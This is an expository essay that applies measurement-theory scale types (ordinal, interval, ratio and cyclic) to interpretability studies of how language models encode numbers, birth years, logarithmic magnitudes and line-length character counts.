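An ordinal scale adds a relation ≿, "at least as great as". This relation must be a weak order, as it is for rods, meaning that it is connected (for any a and b, a ≿ b or b ≿ a) and transitive. The order is called "weak" because it allows ties, such as two people born in the same year. For a finite set A, a numerical representation, meaning a function f with f(a) ≥ f(b) if and only if a ≿ b, exists exactly when ≿ is a weak order.

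The axioms are necessary because ≥ is connected and transitive on the numbers. To show that they are sufficient, let f(a) be the number of members c of A for which a ≿ c. If a ≿ b, then by transitivity every member counted for b is also counted for a, so f(a) ≥ f(b). If a ≿ b is false, then b ≿ a by connectedness, so every member counted for a is also counted for b. Since b itself is counted for b but not for a, f(b) > f(a).

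Suppose four people were born in 1879, 1902, 1902 and 1985, and ≿ means "born at least as late as". The function f gives them 1, 3, 3 and 4. Any other representation g must put them in the same order with the same ties, so a strictly increasing function turns f into g. These values don't show that the first gap was 23 years and the last was 83.

Connectedness can fail in practice. *Towards Ordinal Data Science* (Stumme, Dürrschnabel and Hanika, 2023) gives an example from the 2022–23 German football season. Borussia Dortmund won more matches than Bayern München, 22 to 21, but also lost more, 7 to 5. If a better team must be at least as good on both counts, neither team is better and no single number can represent the relation.

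Birth years satisfy the axioms by definition, and so does the relation "at least as far along direction w" among vectors. A language model's answers to comparison questions may not, because they could be circular, with A born before B, B before C, and C before A.

### A direction and a horseshoe

Activations can carry order in two ways. In the first, the centroids rise along a direction w, so w·f(v) increases with the value v. A later unit could then compare two values by comparing their dot products with w. In the second, the values lie in order along a bent curve, but the curve does not rise all the way along any single direction.

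Five points in a plane show the difference. The values 1 to 5 lie at (−2, 0), (−3, 3), (0, 4), (3, 3) and (2, 0), which form a horseshoe with its ends curled inwards. Each point is √10, or about 3.16, from the next, and all other pairs are at least 4 apart. Linking every pair closer than 3.5 gives the chain 1–2–3–4–5, which correctly places 2 between 1 and 3, and 3 between 2 and 5.

Suppose some linear function px + qy rose at every step along this chain. The four steps would require:

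- from 1 to 2: −p + 3q > 0
- from 2 to 3: 3p + q > 0
- from 3 to 4: 3p − q > 0
- from 4 to 5: −p − 3q > 0

Adding the conditions for the two end steps gives −2p > 0, and adding those for the two middle steps gives 6p > 0. These cannot both hold, so no such function exists, and the horseshoe preserves betweenness along the curve but not order along a line.

As with the curve of years, the distances between points don't determine which end comes first, because reflecting the horseshoe left to right swaps 1 with 5 and 2 with 4 but leaves every distance unchanged. A nonlinear function, such as the angle around a point inside the horseshoe, could still recover the order, but one would have to show that later layers compute something like it.

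A rank correlation can be high despite this failure. The horizontal coordinates of the five points are −2, −3, 0, 3 and 2. Their Spearman correlation with the values is 0.8, even though they reverse the order of 1 and 2 and of 4 and 5. Some horseshoes do have a rising direction. If we move the two ends out to (−4, 0) and (4, 0), the horizontal coordinate rises from each value to the next.

Horseshoes are common in plots of ordered data. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured the distance between two members by how often they voted differently, compressed the larger distances, and plotted the members to match these compressed distances. Each party formed a horseshoe. The paper proves that a hidden order, here political left to right, produces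 this shape when only the distances between near neighbours are reliable. If activations for years form a horseshoe, that is therefore reasonable evidence that neighbouring years have similar activations, but the bend itself may have no meaning.

### Steering birth years

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for directions along which a numeric property rises in four language models, including Llama 2 13B. For each of six properties, such as birth year, population and elevation, they took 1,000 well-known people or places and asked the model for the value. They recorded the activation at the last token of each name and used partial least squares regression to find the few directions along which activations varied most closely with the model's answers. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions accounted for 91% of the variance in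 birth years. Elevation had the poorest fit, at 43%.

They then steered the model by adding a multiple of one direction to the activations around a name, across five layers, and asked the question again. The table shows some of the answers for the philosopher Karl Popper, born in 1902, at edit weights from −1 to 1.

| Edit weight | Year, steering along direction 1 | Year, steering along direction 5 |
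|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

Larger weights mostly gave later years. The Spearman correlation between weight and year was 0.91 for direction 1, despite the jump to 1619, and 0.98 for direction 5. For birth year, the correlation averaged 0.84 across 100 people whom Heinzerling and Inui had not used to find the directions. It was 0.88 for elevation, although elevation had been the hardest property to read from the activations, and only 0.55 for longitude, which wraps around at 180° and so has no consistent order.

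These results support only an ordinal claim. A Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so stretching or compressing either variable without changing its order leaves the correlation the same. It therefore cannot distinguish an ordinal scale from an interval scale. The answers also changed in unequal steps. Along direction 5, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 added 35 years, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 added 4. For the population of the German town of Zittau, the first small step took the answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and later steps took it to 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui conclude that the activation space is "apparently monotonic" but not linear in this direction. They suggest that the jumps may come partly from the way models write numbers and from figures that are common in training text, such as the population of the Earth. If so, the uneven answers don't rule out equal steps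 in the activations.

It is also unclear which quantity the directions order. Steering along birth-year directions also shifted answers about year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this effect is expected, since people born later tend to die later. But in the smaller Llama 2 7B, steering affected other properties almost as consistently (average correlation 0.53) as the intended one (0.65). Heinzerling and Inui suggest that properties in this model may share a general direction from small to large.

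### Later tests of order

A comparison question tests order more directly than a request for a birth year. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) gave three models questions like "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" and shifted the second person's activation along a birth-year direction. This changed the yes-or-no answer more often than a shift in a random direction did. The gap was much narrower for latitude, where the model they tested answered little better than chance even without a shift. The result indicates that the models use the birth-year direction when comparing birth years, but El-Shangiti and colleagues counted all changed answers together. A stricter test would check that the answer changes only when the shift moves the second person's birth year past the first's.

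Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained small networks only on comparisons between neighbours in a hidden sequence of 10, 15 or 20 items, then tested them on pairs farther apart. As the networks learned to compare these unseen pairs, their vectors for the items moved closer to a line. For 15 items, position along the main component had a correlation of 0.96 with rank. With further training, the vectors moved away from the line and the networks became less accurate on unseen pairs.

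Singh also explains why a line should form. The argument assumes that the network scores each item by a dot product with a fixed direction w, that neighbours' scores must differ by at least γ, and that training favours short vectors. Any part of a vector at right angles to w adds length without changing the score, so the shortest vectors all lie along w. Any gap wider than γ also adds length, so the items in the ideal solution are equally spaced. Equal spacing alone is therefore not evidence of an interval scale, since it arises here even though the training data contained nothing about the sizes of differences. In the trained networks, the items at the two ends lay farther out than this argument predicts.

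Other results show that reading a number off activations is easier than finding an order in their arrangement. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied how three language models represent numerals in ordinary text, grouped by powers of ten. At the best layers, linear probes explained 54% to 69% of the variance on new text. But the groups' centroids spread over four or five components with no clear progression, and in the two Gemma models none of the leading sparse-autoencoder features rose or fell steadily with the size of the number. Even a few rising features would have been weak evidence of order, since some can look monotonic merely because of how researchers select them. Bassi and Tomar contrast their finding with Heinzerling and Inui's, which they mistakenly attribute to encoder models. The findings more likely differ because Bassi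 and Tomar studied numerals that appear in the text, while Heinzerling and Inui studied facts that models recall about named people and places.

Even a single dominant component may not indicate an order. In experiments with nested brackets, more than 90% of the variance among the centroids for depths 0 to 10 lay along one component. In Gemma-2-2B, however, depth 0 had its own direction and depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. Much of that component may only separate "outside any bracket" from "inside one", which is a category with two values.

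### Parity and magnitude in the same activations

One set of activations can encode different variables at different scale types. Hu and colleagues studied the numbers 1 to 9, written as digits and as words, in several language models. In Qwen2.5-Math, they used linear regression to find a magnitude axis and took the difference between the average activations for odd and even numbers as a parity axis. The angle between the two axes was 88.8°, almost a right angle. A similar axis separating prime from composite numbers was 68.8° from the magnitude axis.

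Parity is a nominal variable with two values. Swapping the labels "odd" and "even" loses no information, so the odd numbers can be on either side of the axis. Magnitude is at least ordinal, because reversing its axis would turn larger into smaller. Hu and colleagues also provide evidence of this order without fitting an axis to labels. Principal components of number activations from both Wikipedia sentences and the constructed prompts showed the numbers in sequence, and numbers closer in value had more similar activations.

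The angles are limited evidence about the network because they depend partly on the average magnitude of each group. The odd numbers from 1 to 9 average 5, and so do the even numbers, so a regression that predicts magnitude accurately must have an average output of about 5 for both groups. The dot product of its weight vector with the difference between the groups' average activations is then about zero, so the magnitude and parity axes are nearly perpendicular regardless of how the network represents parity. The primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 average 4.25 and the composites 4, 6, 8 and 9 average 6.75, so the same reasoning predicts that the primality axis is not perpendicular to the magnitude axis.

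One of Hu and colleagues' prompts reads "The set of odd numbers includes three", so the activation at "three" may encode parity because of the word "odd" rather than the number. Prompts that never mention parity would avoid this problem. Hu and colleagues also did not steer along either axis, so their results don't show whether the model uses these axes. If it does, shifting activations along the parity axis should change its answer about whether a number is odd but not its answer about which of two numbers is larger.

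## Differences, ratios and logarithmic spacing

An ordinal scale places 10 between 1 and 100 but does not represent how far it is from each. Interval scales also represent how the gaps compare in size, and their axioms show what a network would have to preserve for its activations to encode more than order.

### Comparing differences

People can compare differences in value before anyone has assigned numbers to them. *Axiomatization of Utility* describes a researcher who presents a housewife with a toaster and a waxer. She may trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she prefers the first trade, the difference in value from toaster to waffle iron is at least as great for her as the difference from waxer to blender. The researcher can compare every difference with every other by making a series of such offers.

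Write ab for the step from a to b, and ab ≿ cd if that step is at least as great as the step from c to d. Steps have a direction, so a step down is smaller than no step at all. The aim is a function f such that

f(b) − f(a) ≥ f(d) − f(c) if and only if ab ≿ cd.

The axioms that Krantz and colleagues give in *Foundations of Measurement* amount to the following:

- **Order on pairs.** The relation ≿ is a weak order on the steps.
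- **Reversal.** If ab ≿ cd, then dc ≿ ba. The larger of two steps up becomes the larger step down when one goes back.
- **Adding adjacent intervals.** If ab ≿ a′b′ and bc ≿ b′c′, then ac ≿ a′c′.
- **Solvability.** If cd is a step up, or no step, and ab is at least as great, then one can mark off a copy of cd from either end of ab. That is, there are objects x and y with ax ~ cd and yb ~ cd, where ~ means that two steps are equal.
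- **Archimedean condition.** A series of equal steps up that stays below some fixed object must come to an end.

All but solvability must hold if f exists. Like the fifth axiom for rods, solvability guarantees that there are enough objects.

The axiom about adjacent intervals fails easily in activation space. For example, four points could lie at A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (2, 0) and D = (2, 1), with the size of each forward interval measured by straight-line distance. AB, BC and CD are all 1 unit long, so the axiom requires AC and BD to be equal. But AC is 2 and BD is √2, about 1.41, because the path turns at C. Straight-line distances between points on a curve therefore may not fit any interval scale, even when neighbouring points are equally spaced.

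When the axioms hold, f is unique up to the choice of a unit and a zero. Adjacent steps ab and bc join to make ac, just as two rods join to make a longer one, so the earlier argument about rods applies to steps. If f and g both represent the steps, there is a positive number α with g(b) − g(a) = α(f(b) − f(a)) for every a and b. Fixing a at some object o and writing β = g(o) − αf(o) gives g(b) = αf(b) + β for every b. A ranking of gaps doesn't by itself show how much larger one gap is than another, but solvability makes this possible by supplying enough intermediate objects to divide one gap into copies of another.

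A finite set usually lacks those intermediate objects. Suppose there are three objects and the second gap is larger than the first. The values 0, 1, 5 and the values 0, 1, 50 both fit, and no change of unit or zero turns one into the other. If the two gaps are equal, only 0, 1, 2 fits, up to a change of unit or zero. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies which comparisons determine the values of n + 1 ordered objects up to a choice of unit and zero. These objects have n gaps, so fixing the gaps up to a common unit takes n − 1 independent equations. With noisy activations, a finding of equal gaps depends on a tolerance the researcher chooses.

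### What a ratio scale adds

Fixing the zero is one way to get a ratio scale. Luce and Suppes give the example of age, which starts at birth whatever the unit. If two admissible scales f and g = αf + β must both assign 0 to the same object z, then β = 0. Only the unit can then vary, so ratios become meaningful.

Concatenation also forces β to be 0. Suppose f and g = αf + β both turn joining into addition. Then g(a ∘ b) = αf(a) + αf(b) + β, but g(a) + g(b) = αf(a) + αf(b) + 2β. These are equal only if β is 0. So to claim that a network encodes numbers on a ratio scale, researchers have to find either an operation that adds them or an activation that the network treats as zero. The activation for the digit "0" qualifies only if later layers treat it as the number that leaves a sum unchanged.

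If a code determines log n only up to a transformation α log n + β, it determines n only up to e^β·n^α, so n is on the log-interval scale described earlier.

### Why there are so few scale types

Stevens's list of scale types came from scientific practice. A later classification derives the main ones from symmetry. An automorphism is a one-to-one map of a structure onto itself that preserves all its relations. Doubling every length, for example, preserves which rods are longer and which rods add up to which. Luce and Narens (1983), in *Symmetry, Scale Types, and Generalizations of Classical Physical Measurement*, classify ordered structures by two properties of their automorphisms:

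- A structure is M-point homogeneous if some automorphism moves any M objects, taken in increasing order, to any other M objects in increasing order.
- It is N-point unique if any two automorphisms that agree at N objects agree everywhere.

The scale type is the pair (M, N) with the largest M and the smallest N that hold. For lengths, exactly one rescaling takes a given length x to a given length y, so the type is (1, 1). For temperatures, 4x − 10 is the only function of the form ax + b that takes 10° to 30° and 20° to 70°. These two values determine where every other temperature goes (15° goes to 50°, for example), so the type is (2, 2).

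| Type | Automorphisms | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | ax, with a > 0 | ratio |
| (1, 2) | axᵖ, with a > 0 and p limited to powers of a fixed number, such as …, ½, 1, 2, 4, … | no common name |
| (2, 2) | ax + b, with a > 0 | interval |
| (∞, ∞) | any strictly increasing function | ordinal |

The example in the second row comes from Luce and Narens's *Classification of real measurement representations by scale type*. The log-interval scale belongs with the interval scale because taking logarithms turns axᵇ into a function of the form ax + b.

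Narens (1981) proved that no ordered structure on the real line has type (3, 3), (4, 4) or any higher type in this series, so these types do not fill the large space between interval and ordinal scales. Theodore Alper extended the result, and Luce (1986), in *Uniqueness and Homogeneity of Ordered Relational Structures*, states what the two established together. Suppose an ordered structure on the real numbers is at least 1-point homogeneous and is N-point unique for some finite N. Then it is 2-point unique, and one can renumber its objects so that every automorphism has the form ax + b and every shift x + s is an automorphism.

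Luce proves a related result, under some further conditions, that shows why two points are enough. Suppose an automorphism φ fixes two objects p and q, and another automorphism ψ fixes p but moves q upwards. Under Luce's conditions, automorphisms that fix p can be applied in either order with the same result, so φ(ψ(q)) = ψ(φ(q)) = ψ(q), and φ also fixes ψ(q). Applying ψ repeatedly gives infinitely many objects that φ fixes. Since the structure is N-point unique for some finite N, φ must fix every object.

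These theorems do not apply directly to a few activations. The only order-preserving map of a finite ordered set onto itself is the identity, so symmetry cannot distinguish one finite scale from another. Luce and Narens doubt that a useful classification of finite structures will ever arise. The theorems become relevant if one treats the tested numbers as samples from a continuous quantity. Any homogeneous, finitely unique scale that preserves more than order can then be renumbered so that its symmetries include shifts. For numbers in a language model, the dispute is about which renumbering is right.

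### One, ten and a hundred

Suppose a network places the numbers 1, 10 and 100 along a line. If position is proportional to the number, the second gap is ten times the first. If position is proportional to the logarithm, the gaps are equal, because the base-10 logarithms are 0, 1 and 2. Both arrangements preserve order, so telling them apart requires comparing gaps. For example, the steps from 10 to 20 and from 100 to 110 are equal in the first arrangement, but in the second the step from 10 to 20 is about seven times as long.

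Cacioli (2026) says in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* that published findings contradict each other on whether language models encode numbers linearly or logarithmically. AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) examined language-model activations with principal components and partial least squares, and found numbers on a logarithmically compressed curve. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) used linear probes in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* and concluded that the encoding is linear.

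The contradiction largely disappears because Zhu and colleagues trained every probe to predict log₂(x) instead of x. They gave two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B addition questions containing numbers of 2 to 10 digits, with 1,000 questions for each length, and chose the logarithm because the numbers covered such a wide range. Their word "linearly" therefore means that a linear function of the activations can predict the logarithm. Cacioli reports that Zhu and colleagues found linear targets to work better than logarithmic ones, but their experiment cannot show this because every probe had a logarithmic target.

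The probes are also weak evidence for logarithmic spacing. They explained nearly all the variance in log₂(x), but the number of digits alone would explain about 99% of it if the numbers of each length were spread evenly over their range. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe mostly tracked the number of digits, giving similar predictions for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10 its predictions were much closer to the true values, but at every layer fewer than half of the probes' estimates came within 1% of the actual number.

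Interventions on Mistral-7B gave mixed evidence that the model uses these values. Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction that a probe had found for the model's answer. When they did this across layers 14 to 19, the model gave a larger answer in 73% of cases. They counted any increase as a success, so the result is evidence only of order.

In a more revealing patching experiment, they gave the model the question "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?" and replaced activations at single digits with those from a run in which the first number was 9999. Probes can read the value of the whole number at its last digit, so if the model relied on this value, patching that digit should have changed the answer to about 11,233. The model answered 6,913, one more than the correct sum, as if only the 8 had changed to a 9. Patching the 7 added 20. For addition, then, the model seems to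 use each digit in its own place, and the whole-number value that probes can read has no visible effect.

### Cacioli's test of distances

Cacioli, an independent researcher, tested the spacing more directly in a single-author preprint. He registered his hypotheses before collecting data. The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. He used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from one second to one year, and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. Each centroid came from five carrier sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity".

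Cacioli measured the distance between the centroids for each of the 325 pairs of the 26 numbers, then compared these distances with three formulas. One used the difference between the numbers, one the difference between their logarithms, and one the difference between their powers n^β, with β fitted to the data. He repeated this for two models, three kinds of magnitude and the 16 layers in the later half of each network, which gave 96 cells.

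In all 96, the distances matched logarithmic differences better than linear ones. For numbers in Llama's best layers, the distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with logarithmic differences, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for linear differences. For durations, the power law fit better still in 9 of Llama's 16 layers and 4 of Mistral's. For numbers, the fitted exponent was about 0.01, which gives almost the same spacing as a logarithm. Cacioli later added a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested it on numbers only. Its distances also matched logarithmic differences better at every layer he compared, but the fit was looser.

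A rank correlation over pairs gives better evidence about gaps than a probe can. It measures whether larger differences between values go with larger distances between vectors, which is close to what a difference structure requires, and it needs no labels to choose a direction. But it averages over many pairs, so a correlation of 0.95 is compatible with many violations of the axioms. Cacioli notes that other smooth, compressed spacings would give similar correlations.

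Cacioli attributes the compression to how often numbers appear in text. If a code has limited room and gives more of it to common values, frequencies proportional to 1/n lead to logarithmic spacing. In 500,000 web documents, he found that frequency fell roughly as 1/n^0.77. In the simplest version of the argument, local spacing is proportional to frequency, so that exponent would produce positions proportional to n^0.23 rather than to log n. Cacioli argues that a range of exponents gives approximately logarithmic codes. He did not train models on altered frequencies, so the evidence for his explanation is only correlational.

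Cacioli's other experiments give little reason to think that the models use this spacing. In one task, the models had to say which of two quantities was larger, given expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5% of the time and Mistral 74.8%. When the quantities were durations or distances, both models performed at chance (47% to 50%), although the spacing of their activations was just as logarithmic. The durations and distances were given in mixed units, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing magnitudes. The registered plan called for a single-unit version in that case, but he did not run it.

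The encoding map also fails when units are mixed, because an interval scale of duration must assign equal values to equal durations. In these models, "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" had different activations, and activations were less alike for the same magnitude in different units than for different magnitudes in the same unit. The activations may therefore preserve the spacing of one chosen set of expressions without encoding duration itself.

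For the intervention, Cacioli trained a linear probe to predict log n and shifted activations along the probe's direction. The probe had an R² of 1.0 at every layer, but a linear probe can fit any target perfectly when there are only 26 centroids. To support the choice of direction, he required the first principal component of the centroids to have a correlation above 0.80 with log n.

In Llama's layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern was modest, the shift changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. In layer 23, where the pattern was clearest, the shift had only 1.2 times the effect of a random one. The corresponding ratios in Mistral were much closer together, at 2.9 and 2.3. These results are exploratory, from an experiment run after the registered version had failed because the models answered its questions almost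 perfectly. The paper gives two different sizes for the layer-23 effect, 0.001 and 0.011.

Cacioli's shifts in late layers may have had no effect because the model had already moved the information it needed from the number tokens. When Zhu and colleagues patched Mistral-7B, replacing activations at the number tokens strongly affected the answer before layer 14, but after layer 20 only replacing those at the last token of the prompt did. If Cacioli's shifts were at the number tokens, layer 23 may have been too late to influence the comparison, however the numbers were spaced there.

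### The logarithm or a compressed number?

Suppose later work confirms that numbers lie at positions proportional to log n. We could then say that the network encodes either the logarithm or the number itself in a compressed form that later layers expand. The coordinates are the same on both descriptions, just as x and eˣ can both represent the length of a rod. The first description is right if later computation uses equal steps in position as equal ratios, and the second is right if it first restores equal differences between numbers.

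Steering alone cannot settle this. Suppose a researcher takes the vector from the activation for 10 to the activation for 20 and adds it to the activation for 100. The model should output 200 if the positions are logarithmic and 110 if they are evenly spaced. An output of 200 would be good evidence for logarithmic spacing at that layer. But it would not show whether the network expands the code before doing anything else with it, because the model has to turn a position into digits to answer at all. The researcher would also need to search later layers for a place where the vector from 10 to 20 takes 100 to 110, and show that answers about differences depend on the activations there.

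Arithmetic gives some indirect evidence about how models space numbers. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 10 lies at 1 and 100 lies at 2. Adding these positions gives 3, the position of their product, 1,000, while their sum, 110, lies at about 2.04. So a model that adds correctly must either convert logarithmic positions back to a linear scale or use a different code. Zhu and colleagues' patching results suggest that Mistral uses digits, and other studies find periodic codes for numbers.

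Expanding the compressed positions would also require high precision. An error of 0.01 in log₁₀ n is an error of about 2.3% in n, or 0.23 when n is 10 and 23 when n is 1,000. To tell 999 from 1,000, the network would have to detect a difference of about 0.0004 in log₁₀ n, which is about 700 times smaller than the gap between log₁₀ 1 and log₁₀ 2. Compressed positions are therefore better suited to rough comparison than to exact sums.

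In Cacioli's comparison task, Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio of the two numbers, rising from 75% when one was 5% larger to 89% when it was three times as large. He estimates that Llama needs a difference of about 20% to tell two numbers apart, with a confidence interval from 4% to 36%. Mistral's accuracy followed the absolute difference more closely, despite similar spacing. Llama's pattern might come from comparing logarithmic positions that all have the same amount of noise, or evenly spaced positions whose noise grows in proportion to the number. The same ambiguity arises in studies of human judgement.

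There is fair evidence that distances between number activations are roughly logarithmic in the later layers of three mid-sized models, but little evidence that these models compute with the logarithm. None of these experiments shows later layers expanding the logarithm. Deciding between the two descriptions requires tracing the computation.

### Subtracting one count from another

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, did this for a different quantity, the number of characters in a line of text. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their company, Anthropic, predicts where lines end in documents with a limited line width, such as 50 characters. To do this, a model must track how many characters the current line contains, subtract that from the width, and check whether the next word fits. The model receives only tokens, so its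 input doesn't include these counts.

They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. A linear probe could predict the count after the second layer with an R² of 0.985, but the 150 averages form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. As two counts move apart, the cosine similarity between their averages falls below zero and then rises above it again. Distance in activation space therefore doesn't rank the differences between counts correctly, so a test like Cacioli's could miss what the model does with the counts.

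The subtraction takes place in attention heads. A head multiplies the activations at the current token and an earlier token by separate matrices, and the larger the dot product of the results, the more it attends to the earlier token. The activation at the current token encodes the number of characters so far in the line, i, and the activation at the previous line break encodes the line's width, k. Before the head applies its matrices, the two curves are only weakly aligned, with a maximum cosine similarity of about 0.25 where i equals k. Afterwards, each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the line break when only a few characters remain, whatever the width of the line.

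A circle shows how a dot product can depend on a difference. If the count i is at (cos ωi, sin ωi) and the width k is at (cos ωk, sin ωk), where ω is a fixed angle per character, their dot product is cos ω(k − i). If a matrix first rotates the count by an angle ωs, the dot product becomes cos ω(k − i − s), which is greatest when k exceeds i by s. If the counts lay on a straight line through the origin, the dot product would be proportional to i times k, so it would keep growing with both and have no peak at a particular difference.

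One such head isn't enough, because its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model has several, each with its own offset. Together, their outputs form a fairly evenly spaced curve in two dimensions that separates the different numbers of remaining characters.

In the theory, the rotation acts like a shift x + s. It maps every count to one larger by about the same amount, so it preserves differences. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most curves of this complexity have no linear map that slides them along themselves, so having one is a real property of the arrangement. This is much stronger evidence for an interval scale than the probe's R², although the offset is only approximately constant.

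The character counts also show that compressed spacing need not mean a logarithmic encoding. Gurnee and colleagues found ten sparse features that each respond to a range of counts. The ranges widen as the counts grow, so the code is finer for small counts. But the heads compare numbers of characters, not ratios. If they compared ratios, they would respond identically to a line with 45 of its 50 characters filled and one with 135 of 150, though 5 characters remain in the first and 15 in the second.

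Interventions support this account. In one prompt, the line had 42 characters so far and a limit of 50, and the next word, "aluminum.", needed ten. Replacing the part of the activations that encodes the count with the average for other counts changed the model's prediction about whether to break the line, as did the same intervention on the number of remaining characters. Removing the six-dimensional count subspace greatly impaired predictions of line breaks but had little effect on predictions of other tokens.

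Replacing one average with another doesn't test whether steps are equal. The head's matrices are better evidence of that, because the same matrices line up counts and widths across the whole range. A causal test would apply the same shift to the count on lines of many widths and check that each line breaks earlier by the same number of characters.

Character counts also have what a ratio scale needs. The line break is a natural zero, and when two pieces of text are joined, their lengths add. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way one attention head could use this, by attending equally to each token on the line and adding vectors proportional to the tokens' lengths. Haiku's heads add the lengths only approximately. Each estimates the count from the number of tokens since the line break, assuming about four characters per token, and then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than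 average. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%. Gurnee and colleagues do not report an operation that combines the vectors for two counts, such as 20 and 30, into the vector for 50, which a ratio scale for the encoded counts themselves would require.

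## Cyclic scales

Character counts increase from a natural zero. Months, compass bearings and clock hours repeat, so they need a scale type that is not on Stevens's list.

### What Stevens's list leaves out

A company whose financial year starts in April may number April as 1, December as 9 and January as 10. This numbering is as good as the usual one, so a scale type for months should permit the change. An interval scale doesn't, because no function of the form ax + b takes the usual numbers for April, December and January (4, 12 and 1) to 1, 9 and 10. An ordinal scale doesn't either, because January has moved from before April to after it. A nominal scale permits the change, but it also permits numbering the months alphabetically, so it preserves none of the calendar's structure.

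Averages have the same problem. In the usual numbering, December and January are 12 and 1, so their average is 6.5, halfway between June and July. In the company's numbering they are 9 and 10, so their average is 9.5, halfway between December and January.

In *Beyond Stevens*, the geographer Nicholas Chrisman complained that his field had accepted the four scale types from psychology without question. Stevens's types assume a number line that goes on forever. Angles don't fit on such a line, because 359° is as far from 0° as 1° is, even though they have a zero and an arbitrary unit (degrees, grads or radians), as a ratio scale does. Seasons also have an order that doesn't depend on which season comes first. Chrisman's later list, from 1998, has ten types, including "cyclical ratio". *NOIR*, a set of lecture slides by Brunsdon, also adds a cyclic scale for angles, times of day and times of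 year.

A single cyclic type is still too coarse for testing activations. A ring of months might preserve only their order round the year, or also the equality of the steps between them, or an addition that wraps round. Each of these structures permits different changes to the positions on the ring.

### Cyclic order

"April is later than February" is true if the count starts in January and false if it starts in March, which makes April month 2 and February month 12. The starting month of a cycle is arbitrary, so the sentence has no truth value. "Going forward from February, you reach April before July" is true wherever the count starts. April 2026 is later than February 2026 because dates with years lie on a line, not a cycle.

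Cyclic order is therefore a relation with three places. Write [a, b, c] if, going forward from a, one meets b before c. Four axioms define it:

- **Cyclicity.** If [a, b, c], then [b, c, a]. If April comes before July starting from February, then July comes before February starting from April.
- **Asymmetry.** [a, b, c] and [c, b, a] never both hold.
- **Transitivity.** Starting from a, if one meets b before c and c before d, then one meets b before d. For a fixed starting point a, "before" behaves like an ordinary order.
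- **Connectedness.** For any three different months, either [a, b, c] or [c, b, a].

Any finite set that satisfies these axioms can be placed on a circle. To prove this for months, we choose any month o as a start and put b before c if [o, b, c]. The axioms make this an ordinary order without ties on the other eleven months, so we can place o at 0° and the rest in order at increasing angles below 360°.

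The remaining triples are those that leave out o. Suppose b, c and d follow o in that order, so that [o, b, c] and [o, c, d]. Cyclicity turns these into [c, o, b] and [c, d, o]. Transitivity, starting from c, then gives [c, d, b], which is equivalent to [b, c, d] by cyclicity. Asymmetry rules out the reverse triple, so the angles match the relation exactly.

Any stretching of the circle that preserves the direction around it is an admissible change to the angles, so the months could all be placed in a quarter of the circle without losing information. Statements about the sizes of the arcs are therefore meaningless.

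A score that counts correct triples can be misleadingly high. Twelve months make 220 triples. If a ring is correct except that April and May are swapped, only the ten triples that contain both months are wrong, so over 95% of the triples are correct even though the ring is not a homomorphism.

The positions of activations on a ring can at most establish their cyclic order up to reversal. A plane in a space with thousands of dimensions has no front or back, so the same ring can be drawn clockwise or anticlockwise. To establish which direction is forward, a researcher needs an operation that the network performs in only one direction, such as computing the next month.

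### Equal steps

A stronger claim also requires some steps around the cycle to be the same size. For example, the distance from March to May is the same as from August to October, and every month is one step from the next.

An uneven ring can preserve the cyclic order of the months without preserving the equal steps between them. Suppose each of the six steps from January to July spans 20° and each of the six from July back to January spans 40°. Rotating the ring by 20° takes January to February but takes July only halfway to August, so no single rotation moves every month to the next.

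If the ring has to preserve both the cyclic order of the months and the equality of the steps between them, each of the twelve steps must be 30°. The only remaining choice is where to put January, so the admissible transformations are rotations. If the encoding doesn't represent direction, reflections are also admissible. Twelve equally spaced positions have 12 rotations and 12 reflections, for a total of 24 transformations.

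An interval scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, but a cycle has a natural unit, the full turn. One can call the full turn 360 degrees, 24 hours or 12 months, but the step from March to June is always a quarter of it. Grötschel, Hanche-Olsen and colleagues (2020) draw on the same contrast in an axiomatic account of plane angles. Anyone can rescale lengths freely, but right angles and straight angles are distinctive in any unit.

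Knowing which steps are equal therefore doesn't determine the cyclic order. The twelve months can be rearranged around the ring in 48 ways that keep equal steps equal, and half of these separate neighbouring months. Those rearrangements involve multiplying positions by 5 or 7 modulo 12, an operation that also matters for sums.

### Addition round the cycle

The rod axioms fail on a circle, as two examples from the computer scientist William Kent show. Adding 200° and 200° gives 40°, so a sum can be smaller than either of its parts. Adding 300° to both 50° and 70° gives 350° and 10°, which reverses their order.

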